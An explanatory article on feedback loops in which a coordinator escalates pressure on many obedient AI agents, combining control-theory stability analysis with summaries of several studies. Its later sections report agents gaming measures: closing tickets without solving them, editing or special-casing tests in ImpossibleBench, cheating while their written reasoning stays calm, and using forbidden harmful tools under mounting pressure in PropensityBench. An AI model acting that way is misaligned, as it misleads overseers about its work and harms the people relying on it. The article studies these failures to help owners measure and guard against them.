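# Urgency escalation loops between a central coordinator and many obedient agents

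## What an urgency escalation loop is and the three ways it fails

In an urgency escalation loop, a central coordinator sends orders to many agents, measures how far their combined result falls short of a target, and makes its orders more urgent each time it finds a gap. The coordinator may be a person or a program. An agent is anything that receives the orders and acts on them, such as a driver with a dispatch app, a heat pump that responds to a signal from the grid, a trading firm that owes collateral, or a language model with access to software tools. The name is only descriptive. Control engineers would treat the pattern as a kind of feedback, and researchers on multi-agent AI discuss similar patterns as "destabilising dynamics".

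In each cycle of the loop, the coordinator issues an order, the agents respond, and the coordinator measures some part of the result. If the measurement is below target, the coordinator issues a stronger order and the cycle repeats. A manager who chases a late delivery goes through the same steps, usually without harm. The weak point is the decision to issue a stronger order, because the coordinator treats every shortfall as a sign of too little pressure, even though shortfalls can have other causes.

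Suppose one coordinator program directs 100 software agents that answer customer support tickets, with a target of 1,000 closed tickets a day. Each agent can properly resolve 8 tickets a day, so the group's honest capacity is 800. An agent can also close a ticket without solving the customer's problem, which takes almost no time. The shortfall is the target minus the result the coordinator measures, so a day of honest work leaves a shortfall of 200. Pressure is the strength of the coordinator's signal. In this example, it is the urgency of the wording, which might rise from "please prioritise the queue" to "close every ticket by midnight, no exceptions". In other systems, it is the size of a penalty, a price or a demand for collateral.

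The compliance measure is the number of closed tickets, which the coordinator treats as a sign of obedience, but the system's owner wants solved problems. Commercial products already use similar measures. Intercom, which sells an AI support agent called Fin, counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or if the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help. A frustrated customer who gives up can therefore count as an "assumed resolution", billed at $0.99. Intercom deducts the resolution if the customer returns to the same conversation, and it charges nothing when Fin detects frustration and passes the customer to a human. These rules bring the count closer to the owner's goal, but a customer who quietly gives up still counts as a success. Intercom uses the count for billing, but a coordinator that pressed its agents for more resolutions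 would be pushing them to raise the same count.

### Feedback, gain and delay

In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2006) use the word "feedback" for two or more changing systems that each influence the other. They warn that simple cause-and-effect reasoning breaks down in such systems because it becomes circular. In the ticket system, the order changes the agents' output, and the output changes the next order. The *Introduction* on FBSwiki, the textbook's companion site, divides control into sensing, computation and actuation. Here, these are the daily count, the choice of the next order, and the order's effect on the agents.

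A shower can illustrate both negative and positive feedback. When the water is cold, the bather turns up the hot tap, and the warmer water removes the reason for turning it. This is negative feedback, in which the response opposes the error that triggered it. If a plumber has crossed the pipes so that the tap marked hot delivers cold water, the bather keeps turning it up and gets colder. This is positive feedback, in which the response adds to the error.

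Even with the pipes the right way round, the water may arrive late. The bather turns the tap, feels nothing, turns it again, and some seconds later is scalded. Senge, in *The Fifth Discipline*, a book on management, draws the lesson that the more drastically the bather turns the knobs, the longer the water takes to reach the right temperature. The mathematician Budd (2021), in *The shower equation*, puts the same situation into one line:

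dT/dt = −k · T(t − d)

T is the gap between the water's temperature and the ideal one, d is the time the water spends in the pipe, and k is how strongly the bather corrects. The temperature changes at each moment according to what the gap was d seconds earlier. Whether it settles or swings depends only on the product of k and d. Below 1/e (about 0.37), the temperature settles without swinging. Between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), it swings and then settles. Above π/2, the swings grow. With a ten-second pipe, correcting 3% of the error per second is safe, but at 20% per second the temperature never settles. Doubling the length of the pipe halves the safe strength of correction.

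Three terms apply to any coordinator. Gain is how much the total result changes per unit of shortfall after one full trip round the loop. Delay is the time from an agent's action until the coordinator's orders reflect it. Damping is anything that makes successive swings smaller. Budd's k is a rate per second, so k · d acts as a gain. It is roughly the correction that builds up before the bather feels any of it.

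### The late response

Suppose the ticket target is 700, which the agents can meet honestly, and they are closing 600. Each morning the coordinator works from the count for the day before yesterday, because yesterday's is never ready. It then changes its pressure enough to move output by the full shortfall in that count, which is a gain of 1. The middle column shows the result, and the right-hand column shows the result with a gain of one half.

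| Day | Tickets closed, gain 1 | Tickets closed, gain ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 600 |
| 2 | 600 | 600 |
| 3 | 700 | 650 |
| 4 | 800 | 700 |
| 5 | 800 | 725 |
| 6 | 700 | 725 |
| 7 | 600 | 713 |
| 8 | 600 | 700 |

With a gain of 1, the total swings between 600 and 800 forever. The agents reach the target on day 3, but on the morning of day 4 the coordinator is still reacting to day 2, so it presses them again. Although every agent complies every day, the correction arrives so late that it adds to the error for part of each cycle. At a gain of 0.5, the swings die away. At any gain above 1, each swing would be larger than the last until the agents reached their limit of 800.

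The coordinator can fix this by correcting less, waiting longer between corrections, or getting fresher counts. With yesterday's figure, the same coordinator would have reached 700 on day 2 and stayed there.

### The impossible order

If the target is 1,000 again and the agents resolve 800 tickets a day, the daily shortfall is 200. A coordinator that adds pressure in proportion to the shortfall adds the same amount every day, so after a month it has raised the pressure thirty times and the agents still resolve 800. Waiting longer or using fresher data doesn't help, because the agents are at their limit and the gain through honest work is zero.

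Agents can still raise the count in other ways. If each agent closes two tickets a day unresolved, the count reaches 1,000, the shortfall disappears and the coordinator records a success, while 200 customers a day get no answer. This is an extreme action, meaning one outside the ordinary range that raises the compliance measure but does harm the coordinator would not have accepted. Older control devices had few ways to take such actions. In the steam-engine governor that Åström and Murray describe, spinning balls fly outward as the engine speeds up and close the throttle, which can only admit more steam or less. A language model with tools has many ways to change a count, and experiments have to measure how readily it uses them under pressure.

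What helps is a lower target, a limit on pressure, or a way for agents to report that they cannot meet the order.

### The self-worsening order

Sometimes obedience widens the gap. Suppose the coordinator deducts a closure whenever the customer comes back, as Intercom does, and every customer with an unresolved ticket comes back the next day. On day 1, the agents resolve 800 tickets and close another 200 without resolving them to reach the target of 1,000. On day 2, those 200 customers return, so resolving 800 tickets adds only 600 to the count, and the agents must close 400 unresolved tickets to reach the target. They must close 600 unresolved tickets on day 3 and 800 on day 4.

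How bad this gets depends on r, the average number of new tickets each false closure brings back, which is the gain of a positive feedback loop. Tomorrow's false closures equal 200 plus r times today's. If half the customers return, r is 0.5, and the daily number climbs from 200 to 300 to 350 and levels off at 400. If all of them return, r is 1, and the number rises by 200 a day without limit. If each customer sends two new tickets, r is 2, and the number more than doubles every day.

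This can happen even when the target is within reach. Suppose the target is again 700 and the agents are closing 690. The coordinator orders hourly progress reports, which take up a quarter of each agent's working time. Capacity drops from 800 to 600, the shortfall grows from 10 to 100, and the coordinator asks for reports every half hour. As with the crossed pipes, the correction makes the problem worse. Asking for fewer reports would do the same damage more slowly, so the coordinator has to withdraw or reverse the order.

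The three failures can look identical on any single morning, because the coordinator sees only one number, which is too low. Holding the pressure constant for a while helps to tell them apart. If the response is late, the count keeps moving and then settles. If the order is impossible, the count stays where it was, provided the agents are still working honestly. If the order is self-worsening, the count improves only when the coordinator eases the pressure. One failure can also lead to another. In the ticket example, the impossible target produced the false closures, and the returning customers then made the order self-worsening.

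### Why obedience matters

Obedient agents respond to an order in the same way, so their changes add up. If 100 agents each closed one ticket more or one fewer at random, the total would typically shift by about 10, because most of the changes would cancel. If all 100 obey an order to close one more, the total rises by 100. An owner who tunes the coordinator's messages on 10 agents and then sends the same messages to 100 therefore multiplies the gain by ten.

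Shared software strengthens the effect. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect a small number of similar models to power many AI agents, which would give those agents shared faults and biases. They also note that markets can become unstable simply because traders with similar strategies act on the same signal at the same time. A central coordinator sends its agents a common signal by design.

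Obedient agents also don't warn the coordinator when a target is too high. If 100 human clerks each had a target of ten tickets, some would object that nobody can do more than eight, and their manager could work out that the group's capacity is 800. A coordinator whose agents never refuse has only the count of closed tickets, which overstates the work done once agents start closing tickets they haven't resolved. Refusals can also mislead, since an agent may decline work it could have done, but the coordinator can at least investigate them.

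### How two reports class the problem

Hammond and colleagues' report for the Cooperative AI Foundation sorts multi-agent failures by the agents' incentives. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals, and collusion is undesirable cooperation. The report separately lists destabilising dynamics as one of seven risk factors that can lead to such failures. These dynamics include feedback loops, cyclic behaviour, chaos, phase transitions (abrupt changes in how the whole system behaves) and distributional shift (conditions unlike those in which a system learned). The late response fits under cyclic behaviour, and the self-worsening order fits under amplifying feedback loops. The impossible order fits less well, because agents that close tickets unresolved have not failed to cooperate, and the total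 they report may be steady.

The evidence behind this part of the taxonomy was thin in early 2025. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that most research on these dynamics had used small, abstract games with simple learning algorithms. The best-known real case they cite is the 2010 flash crash in US shares, which had no central coordinator.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, treats destabilising dynamics as a distinct failure, in which many agents respond to one signal at once and their combined action disturbs the environment they share. In its example, consumers' agents all switch to the cheapest provider, the surge in demand leads that provider to raise its price, the agents all switch to the next one, and the cycle repeats. As in the ticket example, the agents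 act in sync and the correction comes late, but there is no escalation because no one in that market is measuring a shortfall and pressing harder.

The framework sorts risks by who governs the agents, and it places this failure among systems where several organisations share a set of rules. For systems with a single owner, such as the ticket coordinator's, it lists only miscoordination and the spread of errors through the group. The list is explicitly selective, so the omission does not mean that single-owner systems are safe. Some of the failure's contributing conditions are listed as risk factors for these systems, including the "task verification gap", in which no agent checks the final output against what the user wanted, so no agent would catch tickets that were closed unresolved.

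Deliberate coordination between agents was still rare in the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026. The main exception was coding tools, where one agent hands pieces of a task to several workers at once. The framework's suggested remedies for market-wide instability are automatic pauses and mandatory delays before transactions. Both need a shared authority to impose them. The owner of a ticket system can change the target, the wording, the measure and the timing without asking anyone.

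## Estimate the loop's gain and delay

When the agents can meet the target, the loop's gain and delay determine whether repeated corrections settle or oscillate. The owner can estimate both before the coordinator takes charge of the whole group.

Let s be the shortfall at each step, with a negative value meaning that the agents have overshot. In the simplest delayed loop, the next shortfall is the present one minus a fixed fraction of an older one:

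s(t+1) = s(t) − K · s(t − d)

K is the gain, and d is the delay in steps. If the coordinator works from yesterday's count, d is 0. If it works from the count for the day before yesterday, d is 1. From any starting point, the shortfall dies away if K is above zero and below this limit, and otherwise it does not:

K = 2 sin(π / (2(2d + 1)))

Kipnis and Komissarova (2006), in *Stability of a Delay Difference System*, credit the result to Levin and May, who published it in a population biology journal in 1976. Some values are:

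| Delay d (steps) | Largest K with no overshoot | Largest K before swings persist | Length of one swing at that limit (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 14 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 22 |

The second column is the stepwise counterpart of Budd's 1/e, and for d of 1 or more it equals d^d / (d+1)^(d+1). It matters when even one overshoot is harmful. With a delay of two steps, a coordinator that must never overshoot can correct only about a quarter as strongly as one that just has to settle eventually.

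The limit is the gain at which a swing neither grows nor shrinks. To find it, suppose that s(t) = z^t, where z is a complex number. The size of z is the growth per step, and its angle is how far the swing moves round its cycle in one step. Substituting this into the loop gives K = z^d · (1 − z). In a steady swing z has size 1 and some angle ω, so 1 − z has size 2 sin(ω/2) and angle ω/2 − π/2. K is a positive real number, so its size must be 2 sin(ω/2) and the angles on the right must add up to zero:

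dω + ω/2 − π/2 = 0, which gives ω = π / (2d + 1)

Putting this ω into K = 2 sin(ω/2) gives the limit. Matsunaga (1999) completes the proof in *The asymptotic stability of x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0* by showing that every possible swing shrinks while K is below this limit, and that at least one stops shrinking once K reaches it.

The angle also explains why delay lowers the limit. A full cycle takes 2(2d + 1) steps, so the swing is slower when the delay is longer. A slower swing changes less in each step, so a smaller correction is enough to keep it going. The cycle length also helps identify the delay. If a count rises and falls about every ten days under a coordinator that issues daily orders, a delay of about two days is a likely cause.

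### More agents under the same rule

Suppose the ticket coordinator's reports now take a day longer, so that d is 2. The target is 700 tickets and the agents have been closing 600. For every 100 tickets of shortfall, the coordinator's rule adds enough pressure to make each agent close an average of half a ticket more per day. Each agent therefore adds 0.005 to the gain K, so K is 0.5 with 100 agents. The owner then adds 50 agents and changes nothing else, which raises K to 0.75.

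| Day | Tickets closed, 100 agents (K = 0.5) | Tickets closed, 150 agents (K = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 600 |
| 1 | 650 | 675 |
| 2 | 700 | 750 |
| 3 | 750 | 825 |
| 4 | 775 | 844 |
| 5 | 775 | 806 |
| 6 | 750 | 713 |
| 7 | 713 | 605 |
| 8 | 675 | 525 |
| 9 | 650 | 516 |
| 10 | 644 | 587 |

With 100 agents, the total misses the target by 75 at the first peak, 56 at the next trough and 41 at the peak after that. With 150 agents, the misses at those points are 144, 184 and 241. Each is about 30% larger than the one before, and after roughly a month the peaks reach the larger group's honest capacity of 1,200. The misses go from shrinking to growing between 123 and 124 agents.

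Each agent behaves the same way in the larger group as in the smaller one. A test on 100 agents would have passed, and the extra capacity would have looked like a safety margin. A software update that made each of the original 100 agents respond 50% more strongly would have the same effect as adding 50 agents. The simplest protection is to divide the correction by the number of active agents, so that each of 150 agents gets two-thirds as much correction and K stays at 0.5.

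Other sources of pressure count towards the same limit. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) analyses a network in which agents adjust to each other's beliefs while verifiers correct false ones. When both influences arrive with the same delay, their gains add, and the sum must stay below the limit. If the 100 ticket agents also competed on a leaderboard built from the same outdated counts, and this added 0.2 to the gain, the total of 0.7 would be too high even though the coordinator's 0.5 alone would be safe.

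### Corrections already on the way

With a delay of two steps, the coordinator has always issued two orders whose effects it cannot yet see. It could estimate the present shortfall by subtracting their expected effect from the old one. If that estimate were correct, the limit would go back up to 2.

People are bad at this subtraction. In the beer game, a classroom supply-chain exercise, players order stock that arrives after a delay. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) recounts that Sterman traced the game's large swings to players who did not fully count goods they had ordered but not received. Croson and Donohue later removed other causes, such as uncertainty about the pattern of demand, and the swings remained. Language models make the same mistake when they play the game.

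Each player runs its own delayed loop, so the game is better evidence about language models as coordinators than as obedient agents. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), a simulated supply chain with disruptions, the variance of the language models' orders at the retailer was 7 to 25 times the variance of customer demand, compared with 6 to 7 times for a standard scripted ordering rule. The models' stated reasoning suggests that they tracked incoming stock but ordered in bursts, so failure to count may not be the whole explanation. Either way, doing this subtraction in ordinary code is safer than relying on a prompt.

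### The continuous version

Some coordinators adjust pressure continuously instead of once a day. Their loop follows Budd's shower equation, ds/dt = −b · s(t − d), with b in place of Budd's k.

Its limit of π/2 comes from the case where the shortfall swings without growing or shrinking. Substituting s(t) = e^(iωt) gives iω = −b · e^(−iωd). The real part requires cos(ωd) = 0, which first happens at ωd = π/2, when the delay is a quarter of a cycle. The imaginary part requires ω = b · sin(ωd). The sine is 1 at that point, so ω = b and therefore b · d = π/2.

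For long delays, the stepwise limit is close to K · (d + ½) = π/2. The half step is added because a stepwise coordinator holds each order for a whole step. At a delay of two steps, this approximation gives a limit of 0.63, and the exact value is 0.62. With no delay it gives 3.1 when the exact value is 2, so it is unsafe for fast loops.

The same ceiling appears in internet traffic, where computers send more slowly after the network drops their packets. *Design Considerations Based on Stability for a Class of TCP Algorithms* (2025) shows that the traffic stays stable, even when senders have different delays, if each sender's gain is below π/2. That gain rises as dropped packets become rarer, so the condition is hard to meet on a network that drops few.

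### Itkin's model of delayed punishment

Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, applies the continuous limit to an institution that punishes rule-breaking on the basis of old figures. The institution plays the part of the coordinator, and the probability of punishment is its pressure. Let x be the share of agents who break the rules. Then

dx/dt = x(1 − x) · [a − C · p(x(t − d))]

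Here a is what an agent gains by breaking the rules, C is what it loses if punished, and p is the probability of punishment. That probability depends on the share of rule-breakers d time units ago, and rises along an S-shaped curve from near zero when rule-breaking is rare to near one when it is common. Rule-breaking spreads while the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, and shrinks otherwise. The factor x(1 − x) slows the change when nearly all agents behave alike.

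The share stops changing at a level x* where expected punishment cancels the gain, so that C · p(x*) = a. Without delay this balance is stable. Near it, the equation reduces to the shower equation with b = C · x*(1 − x*) · p′(x*), where p′ is the slope of the punishment curve. Setting b · d equal to π/2 gives the critical delay:

d = π / (2 · C · x*(1 − x*) · p′(x*))

A sharper response has a steeper slope, so the same small rise in rule-breaking changes punishment more. This higher gain means the loop can tolerate less delay before it becomes unstable. With the values Itkin uses to check the theory, the critical delay is 0.47 time units, and doubling the sharpness cuts it to about 0.25. The balance is also easier to upset when the population is mixed, because x(1 − x) is largest at one half. Just beyond the critical delay, the share starts to swing within fixed bounds. Itkin proves that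 these swings grow gradually from zero for every punishment curve in this S-shaped family.

A simulation then tests the idea on 240 agents in a network of six communities. At each of 500 steps, an agent chooses loyal, moderate or radical behaviour. Radical behaviour pays best but costs most when punished. The institution averages the agents' activity into an alarm level, and it sets the probability of punishment from the alarm some steps earlier. Itkin compared three kinds of agent:

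- Fixed-policy agents choose at random with constant odds and ignore the alarm.
- Reactive agents follow a threshold rule based on current signals, including the delayed alarm, and remember nothing from earlier steps.
- Learning agents use Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how well each action pays in each situation, so past punishments influence later choices.

The table gives the share of 50 runs that ended in what Itkin calls "runaway".

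| Delay (steps) | Fixed-policy | Reactive | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

Runs with reactive agents became unstable abruptly, with 90% stable at a delay of two steps and 62% running away at three. These agents all turned radical when the alarm was low, and the next swing was under way by the time punishment arrived. With learning agents, sharper responses made runaway more common, as predicted. At a delay of 15 steps, 16% of runs ran away with the gentlest response and 64% with the sharpest.

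A run counts as "runaway" here if the share of radical agents exceeds 40% at any point in its second half. In every such run, the average share over that half was 30% or less, so the word describes large, bounded swings, not a permanent takeover. The share of runs that count as runaway depends on the threshold. For reactive agents at a delay of 20, all runs count with a threshold of 30%, and 64% count with a threshold of 50%, but the ranking of the three kinds of agent stays the same.

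Itkin concludes that reacting to stale signals destabilises the group and that learning partly protects it. The evidence for the first claim is stronger. Fixed-policy agents ignore the signal, so comparing them with reactive agents isolates the effect of reacting. The evidence for learning comes from a comparison with a single threshold rule, and when there was no delay, only about 42% of the learning agents' runs were stable, compared with all of the reactive agents' runs.

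The reactive group is the closest match for a coordinator's obedient agents, because an agent that carries out the latest order also ignores what happened last time. The match is loose, though, because Itkin's agents pursue their own rewards and the institution averages their activity, so adding agents does not raise the gain as it does in the ticket example. The model is also one author's work and is stylised, with three possible actions and no language models. Itkin acknowledges that delay does not destabilise every system of this kind, citing a 2012 analysis by Iijima in which the balance stays stable whatever the delay.

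### Language models in a delayed loop

Itkin's study of delayed verification put language models in a loop. Groups of agents estimated the answers to eight numeric questions over some twenty rounds. A separate program with access to the true answers suggested a correction equal to half of each agent's earlier error, and the agents had instructions to follow both the suggestions and one another's estimates. A gain of 0.5 is far below the stability limit of 2 when the errors are fresh, but above the limit of 0.28 when they are five rounds old.

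The results followed the formula. Across six models, the group's estimate swung clearly to both sides of the truth in 58% to 100% of runs with the five-round lag, and in 0% to 4% with no lag. These lags are corrected, because Itkin discovered after the runs that the code had mislabelled them. The runs were too short to show whether the swings would have lasted, but they do show that models told to obey will pass a late correction on to the group's total, as the formula assumes.

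A second experiment, which gave agents more freedom, was inconclusive. A verifier commented on their answers to 400 factual questions, either immediately or five rounds late. The agents declined to answer so often that Itkin could not tell whether the delay made their errors more variable.

General theory does not yet cover loops with many agents. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) gives stability conditions for a single AI agent in a feedback loop and leaves groups of agents to future work. An owner therefore has to measure the loop's gain and delay.

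### Measure with a small step change

Process engineers routinely make such measurements with what they call a bump test. They pause the automatic corrections, wait for the output to settle, change the input by a small amount and hold it there. *Quantifying Dynamic Process Behavior*, a tutorial from the engineering site Control Guru, lists three things to read from the response: how far the output moves, how fast it moves, and how long it takes to start moving. *First Order Plus Dead Time (FOPDT)*, from the teaching site APMonitor, gives the usual equation for them:

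τ · dy/dt = −y(t) + g · u(t − θ)

Here u is the input and y is the output, both measured as changes from their starting levels. The process gain g is the final change in output divided by the change in input. The dead time θ is the delay before the output starts to change, and the time constant τ is the time it then takes to complete about 63% of its change.

Suppose the ticket coordinator's pressure runs from 0 to 100. The owner holds it at 40, and the agents close 640 tickets a day. When the owner raises it to 44, they settle at 660, so the process gain is 20 / 4 = 5 tickets per point. K is the gain of the whole loop, so it also includes the coordinator's rule. If the rule adds 0.1 points for each missing ticket, K is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

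The delay d is the number of orders that the coordinator would have issued between the change and the first order that could take its effect into account. If the owner raises the pressure on Monday morning and Monday's count is ready on Thursday morning, the coordinator would have issued Tuesday's and Wednesday's orders without seeing the effect, so d is 2. If the agents respond gradually, treating the time constant as extra delay is the cautious choice.

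A language-model coordinator adds its processing time to the loop's delay. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of such systems, treats this time as a delay in the control loop and a failed or timed-out request as a lost message. A test at a quiet hour can miss both long delays and failed requests, so the owner should also measure the delay at the busiest time and plan for the slow cases instead of the average.

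Random variation limits how small the step can be. If the daily count varies by about 10 tickets (one standard deviation) and the owner averages ten days before the change and ten settled days after it, the measured move of 20 tickets is uncertain by about 9 either way. K could then be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.72, a range that includes the limit of 0.62. A step of 8 points would narrow the range to between 0.39 and 0.61, just below the limit. *Robust identification of first-order plus dead-time model from step response* (Bi, Cai and colleagues) uses linear regression to get all three numbers directly from one test, which is more systematic than reading them off a graph. The owner should also check a sample of closures during the test, because false closures would inflate the measured gain.

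### When the gain changes with load

One test measures the gain at only one workload. Agents with spare time may close 7 more tickets per point of pressure, while agents near their limit close only 1 more. With the same rule of 0.1 points per missing ticket, K is 0.7 in a quiet week and 0.1 in a busy one. Tuning in the busy week is dangerous because the coordinator looks sluggish, so the owner makes it more aggressive, and the loop starts to swing when the load falls.

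The owner can repeat the step test at several loads and with different numbers of agents, then set a fixed rule for the highest gain found. This rule is safe but slow when the gain is low. The owner can instead change the rule with the operating level, which engineers call gain scheduling. Control Guru's *Parameter Scheduling and Adaptive Control of Nonlinear Processes* advises choosing the settings by the measured output rather than the target or the controller's own signal. The target shows only where the output should be, and the controller's signal also changes when it is correcting for a disturbance. For the ticket coordinator, that means using the actual closing rate and the number of agents at work.

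The schedule must change slowly. *Gain Scheduling*, a set of lecture slides by Bernhardsson and Åström from Lund University, shows a loop that responds equally well at every fixed setting of one parameter but becomes unstable when that parameter oscillates quickly. Testing each setting separately would miss this instability. If the number of ticket agents rises and falls within hours but the count takes days to arrive, the owner should keep the cautious fixed rule.

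## Find out what agents do when an order cannot be met

Tuning the gain and delay does not help when the target is out of reach. As the pressure mounts, the agents may keep working honestly and fall short, report that the order is impossible, or take an extreme action that makes the shortfall disappear. The owner needs to know how much pressure it takes before they resort to an extreme action.

### The pressure at which an agent switches

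A simple choice rule shows how pressure can change what an agent does as well as how hard it works. Suppose an agent picks the action with the highest value of

pressure × compliance − cost

Compliance is the fraction of the target that the coordinator will credit. Cost is everything that counts against the action for the agent, including effort, the risk of getting caught, and any trained reluctance to break rules. Suppose a target of 1,000 tickets is split evenly among 100 agents, so each gets 10. An agent that works honestly resolves 8 of them, for a compliance of 0.8 and a cost of 1. If it also closes the other 2 without resolving them, compliance rises to 1.0 and cost rises to 5.

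| Pressure | Value of honest work | Value of closing tickets unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 |
| 20 | 15 | 15 |
| 30 | 23 | 25 |

The agent works honestly until pressure passes 20, then closes tickets without resolving them. The switching point is the extra cost of a false closure divided by its extra compliance, or (5 − 1) / (1.0 − 0.8) = 20. Pressure multiplies the gap in compliance while the cost stays fixed, so under this rule enough pressure will outweigh any finite cost. Audits that raised the cost of a false closure from 5 to 9 would only move the switching point to 40.

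A harder target lowers the switching point. If the target were 1,600, honest work would earn only 0.5, and the agent would switch at a pressure of 8 if nothing else changed. If the target were 800 or less, honest work would earn full compliance, and the agent would gain nothing by switching, whatever the pressure.

The coordinator gets little warning before the agents switch actions. Suppose pressure starts at 2 and rises by 2 a day. The count stays at 800 through day 9, the two actions tie on day 10, and on day 11 all the agents switch and the count jumps to 1,000. If the agents' costs differ, they switch on different days and the count climbs gradually, which looks just like a group responding to encouragement. The coordinator stops adding pressure once the shortfall is gone, but the pressure stays above the agents' switching point unless the coordinator also reduces it. A ceiling below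 20 would have prevented the switch.

Language models don't necessarily weigh actions this way, and nobody can directly measure how much weight a model gives each one. But experiments can still test the rule, which predicts that agents will abandon honest work suddenly and only where it falls short of the target.

### A rare action in a large group

An action that is rare for one agent can be common in a group. If each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of taking an extreme action in a round, the chance that none does is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so at least one does in about 63% of rounds. With 10 agents the figure is about 10%, and with 1,000 it is nearly 100%.

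For at least one of the 100 agents to take an extreme action in only 1% of rounds, each agent's chance of doing so would have to be about 0.01% per round. An owner would struggle to confirm a rate that low. If 300 trials of one agent produce no extreme action, the owner can be about 95% confident that the agent's rate is below 1%. Reaching the same confidence for 0.01% takes about 30,000 trials with no extreme action.

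This calculation assumes that the agents fail independently. Agents that run the same model and receive the same order are likely to fail together, so extreme actions would occur in fewer rounds but in larger numbers, still averaging one per round. This is less harmful for an action such as deleting a shared database, because one agent is enough to do the damage and fewer rounds would include a deletion. It is worse for false closures, which the owner could correct if they came a few at a time.

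### How the count rewards the wrong agents

Suppose one agent is less reluctant to cheat than the others and starts early. It reports 10 tickets while the other 99 report 8. A coordinator that sees only these counts will ease off the cheating agent, which shows no shortfall, and press the honest ones harder, which brings them closer to cheating too. It may also send the cheating agent more tickets or copy its methods to the rest, because that agent appears to perform best. If the coordinator learns from experience, it will use its most urgent wording sooner next time, because the improvement came just after that wording.

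In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) gave agents tasks in which a strict rule conflicted with the request. In one task, the agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m., but a rule banned air travel and no train arrived in time. All five models they tested followed fewer rules under high pressure than under low pressure. GPT-4o went from following 71% of the rules to 55%, but from achieving 61% of its goals to 69%, so a coordinator that measured only goals would have concluded that the pressure was working.

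Gemini 2.5 Pro did not follow this pattern. Its rule-following fell further, from 69% to 47%, and its goal achievement also fell, from 66% to 59%. The goal measure is imperfect for this purpose because it counts a well-explained refusal as a success when the task is impossible.

### What repeated failure does without added urgency

Some agents cheat on impossible orders even when nobody raises the pressure. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written specification. A specification might imply that a function should return 2, while the altered test passes only if it returns 3. Agents had instructions not to change the tests and to stop and explain if they found a faulty one. An honest agent would therefore pass none of these tasks, and every pass is an extreme action that a coordinator reading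 only test results would record as a success.

When a single test was wrong, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks from large software projects but only 2.9% of the small, self-contained problems. A cheating rate measured on one kind of work may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate on another.

Some agents edited the tests. Others left the tests alone but wrote code that recognised them and returned the expected answer, or that reported any two values as equal. These agents obeyed the ban on changing tests but defeated its purpose. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods.

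The agents could submit up to ten times, and after each failure they saw which tests had failed. Compared with a single submission, this raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% on tasks where two tests contradicted each other, and the pass rate from 80% to 83% on the original, solvable tasks. The messages did not become more urgent, so the increase in cheating reflects repeated failure and extra chances to cheat.

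Research on a model's internal activity suggests one way failure could lead to cheating. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories for each of 171 emotions, about characters who felt that emotion. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories and extracted a typical pattern for each emotion, which they could measure or strengthen during other tasks. They stress that these patterns do not imply that the model feels anything.

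Anthropic's post *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a task in which the model was asked to write a function to meet an impossible time limit. The "desperate" pattern was weak during the first attempt, grew after each failure, and peaked when the model considered cheating. It faded once the cheat passed the tests. To test whether the pattern caused cheating, the researchers artificially strengthened it in similar tasks, and the model cheated more. It cheated less when they strengthened the "calm" pattern.

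In some runs with the "desperate" pattern strengthened, the model cheated more while its written reasoning stayed calm, so a coordinator that scans its agents' messages for signs of strain could miss the problem. In a separate scenario, the same pattern spiked as the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained. Urgent orders might therefore lead to cheating by activating the same pattern that failure does. But the coding experiments did not vary the urgency of the order, and all of these results come from one model, studied by its own developer.

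### What rising pressure adds

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing a coordinator that keeps pressing. Each agent had a task and two tools that could complete it. One was safe and permitted, but it always returned an error with a note that the fault lay in the system rather than the agent's request. The other worked, but the instructions forbade it and described the harm it would do. The tasks covered cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security, and attempts by AI systems to copy themselves or gain resources.

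The agent then received up to twelve messages, each applying more pressure than the last. Depending on the version, they stressed deadlines, money, scarce resources, the agent's replacement, its chance to gain influence, or the low risk of getting caught. The first messages were automated notices, and later ones came from executives and board members. Whenever the agent gave up, it received the next message. The run ended when the agent used the forbidden tool or the messages ran out.

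The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each model used the forbidden tool. The right-hand column counts a use at any stage, including the stage before the first pressure message.

| Model | No pressure | Up to twelve messages |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 |
| o4-mini | 7.8 | 15.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9 | 22.9 |
| o3-mini | 15.6 | 33.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 46.1 |
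| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9 | 55.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5 | 68.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8 | 75.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 |
| Average | 18.6 | 46.9 |

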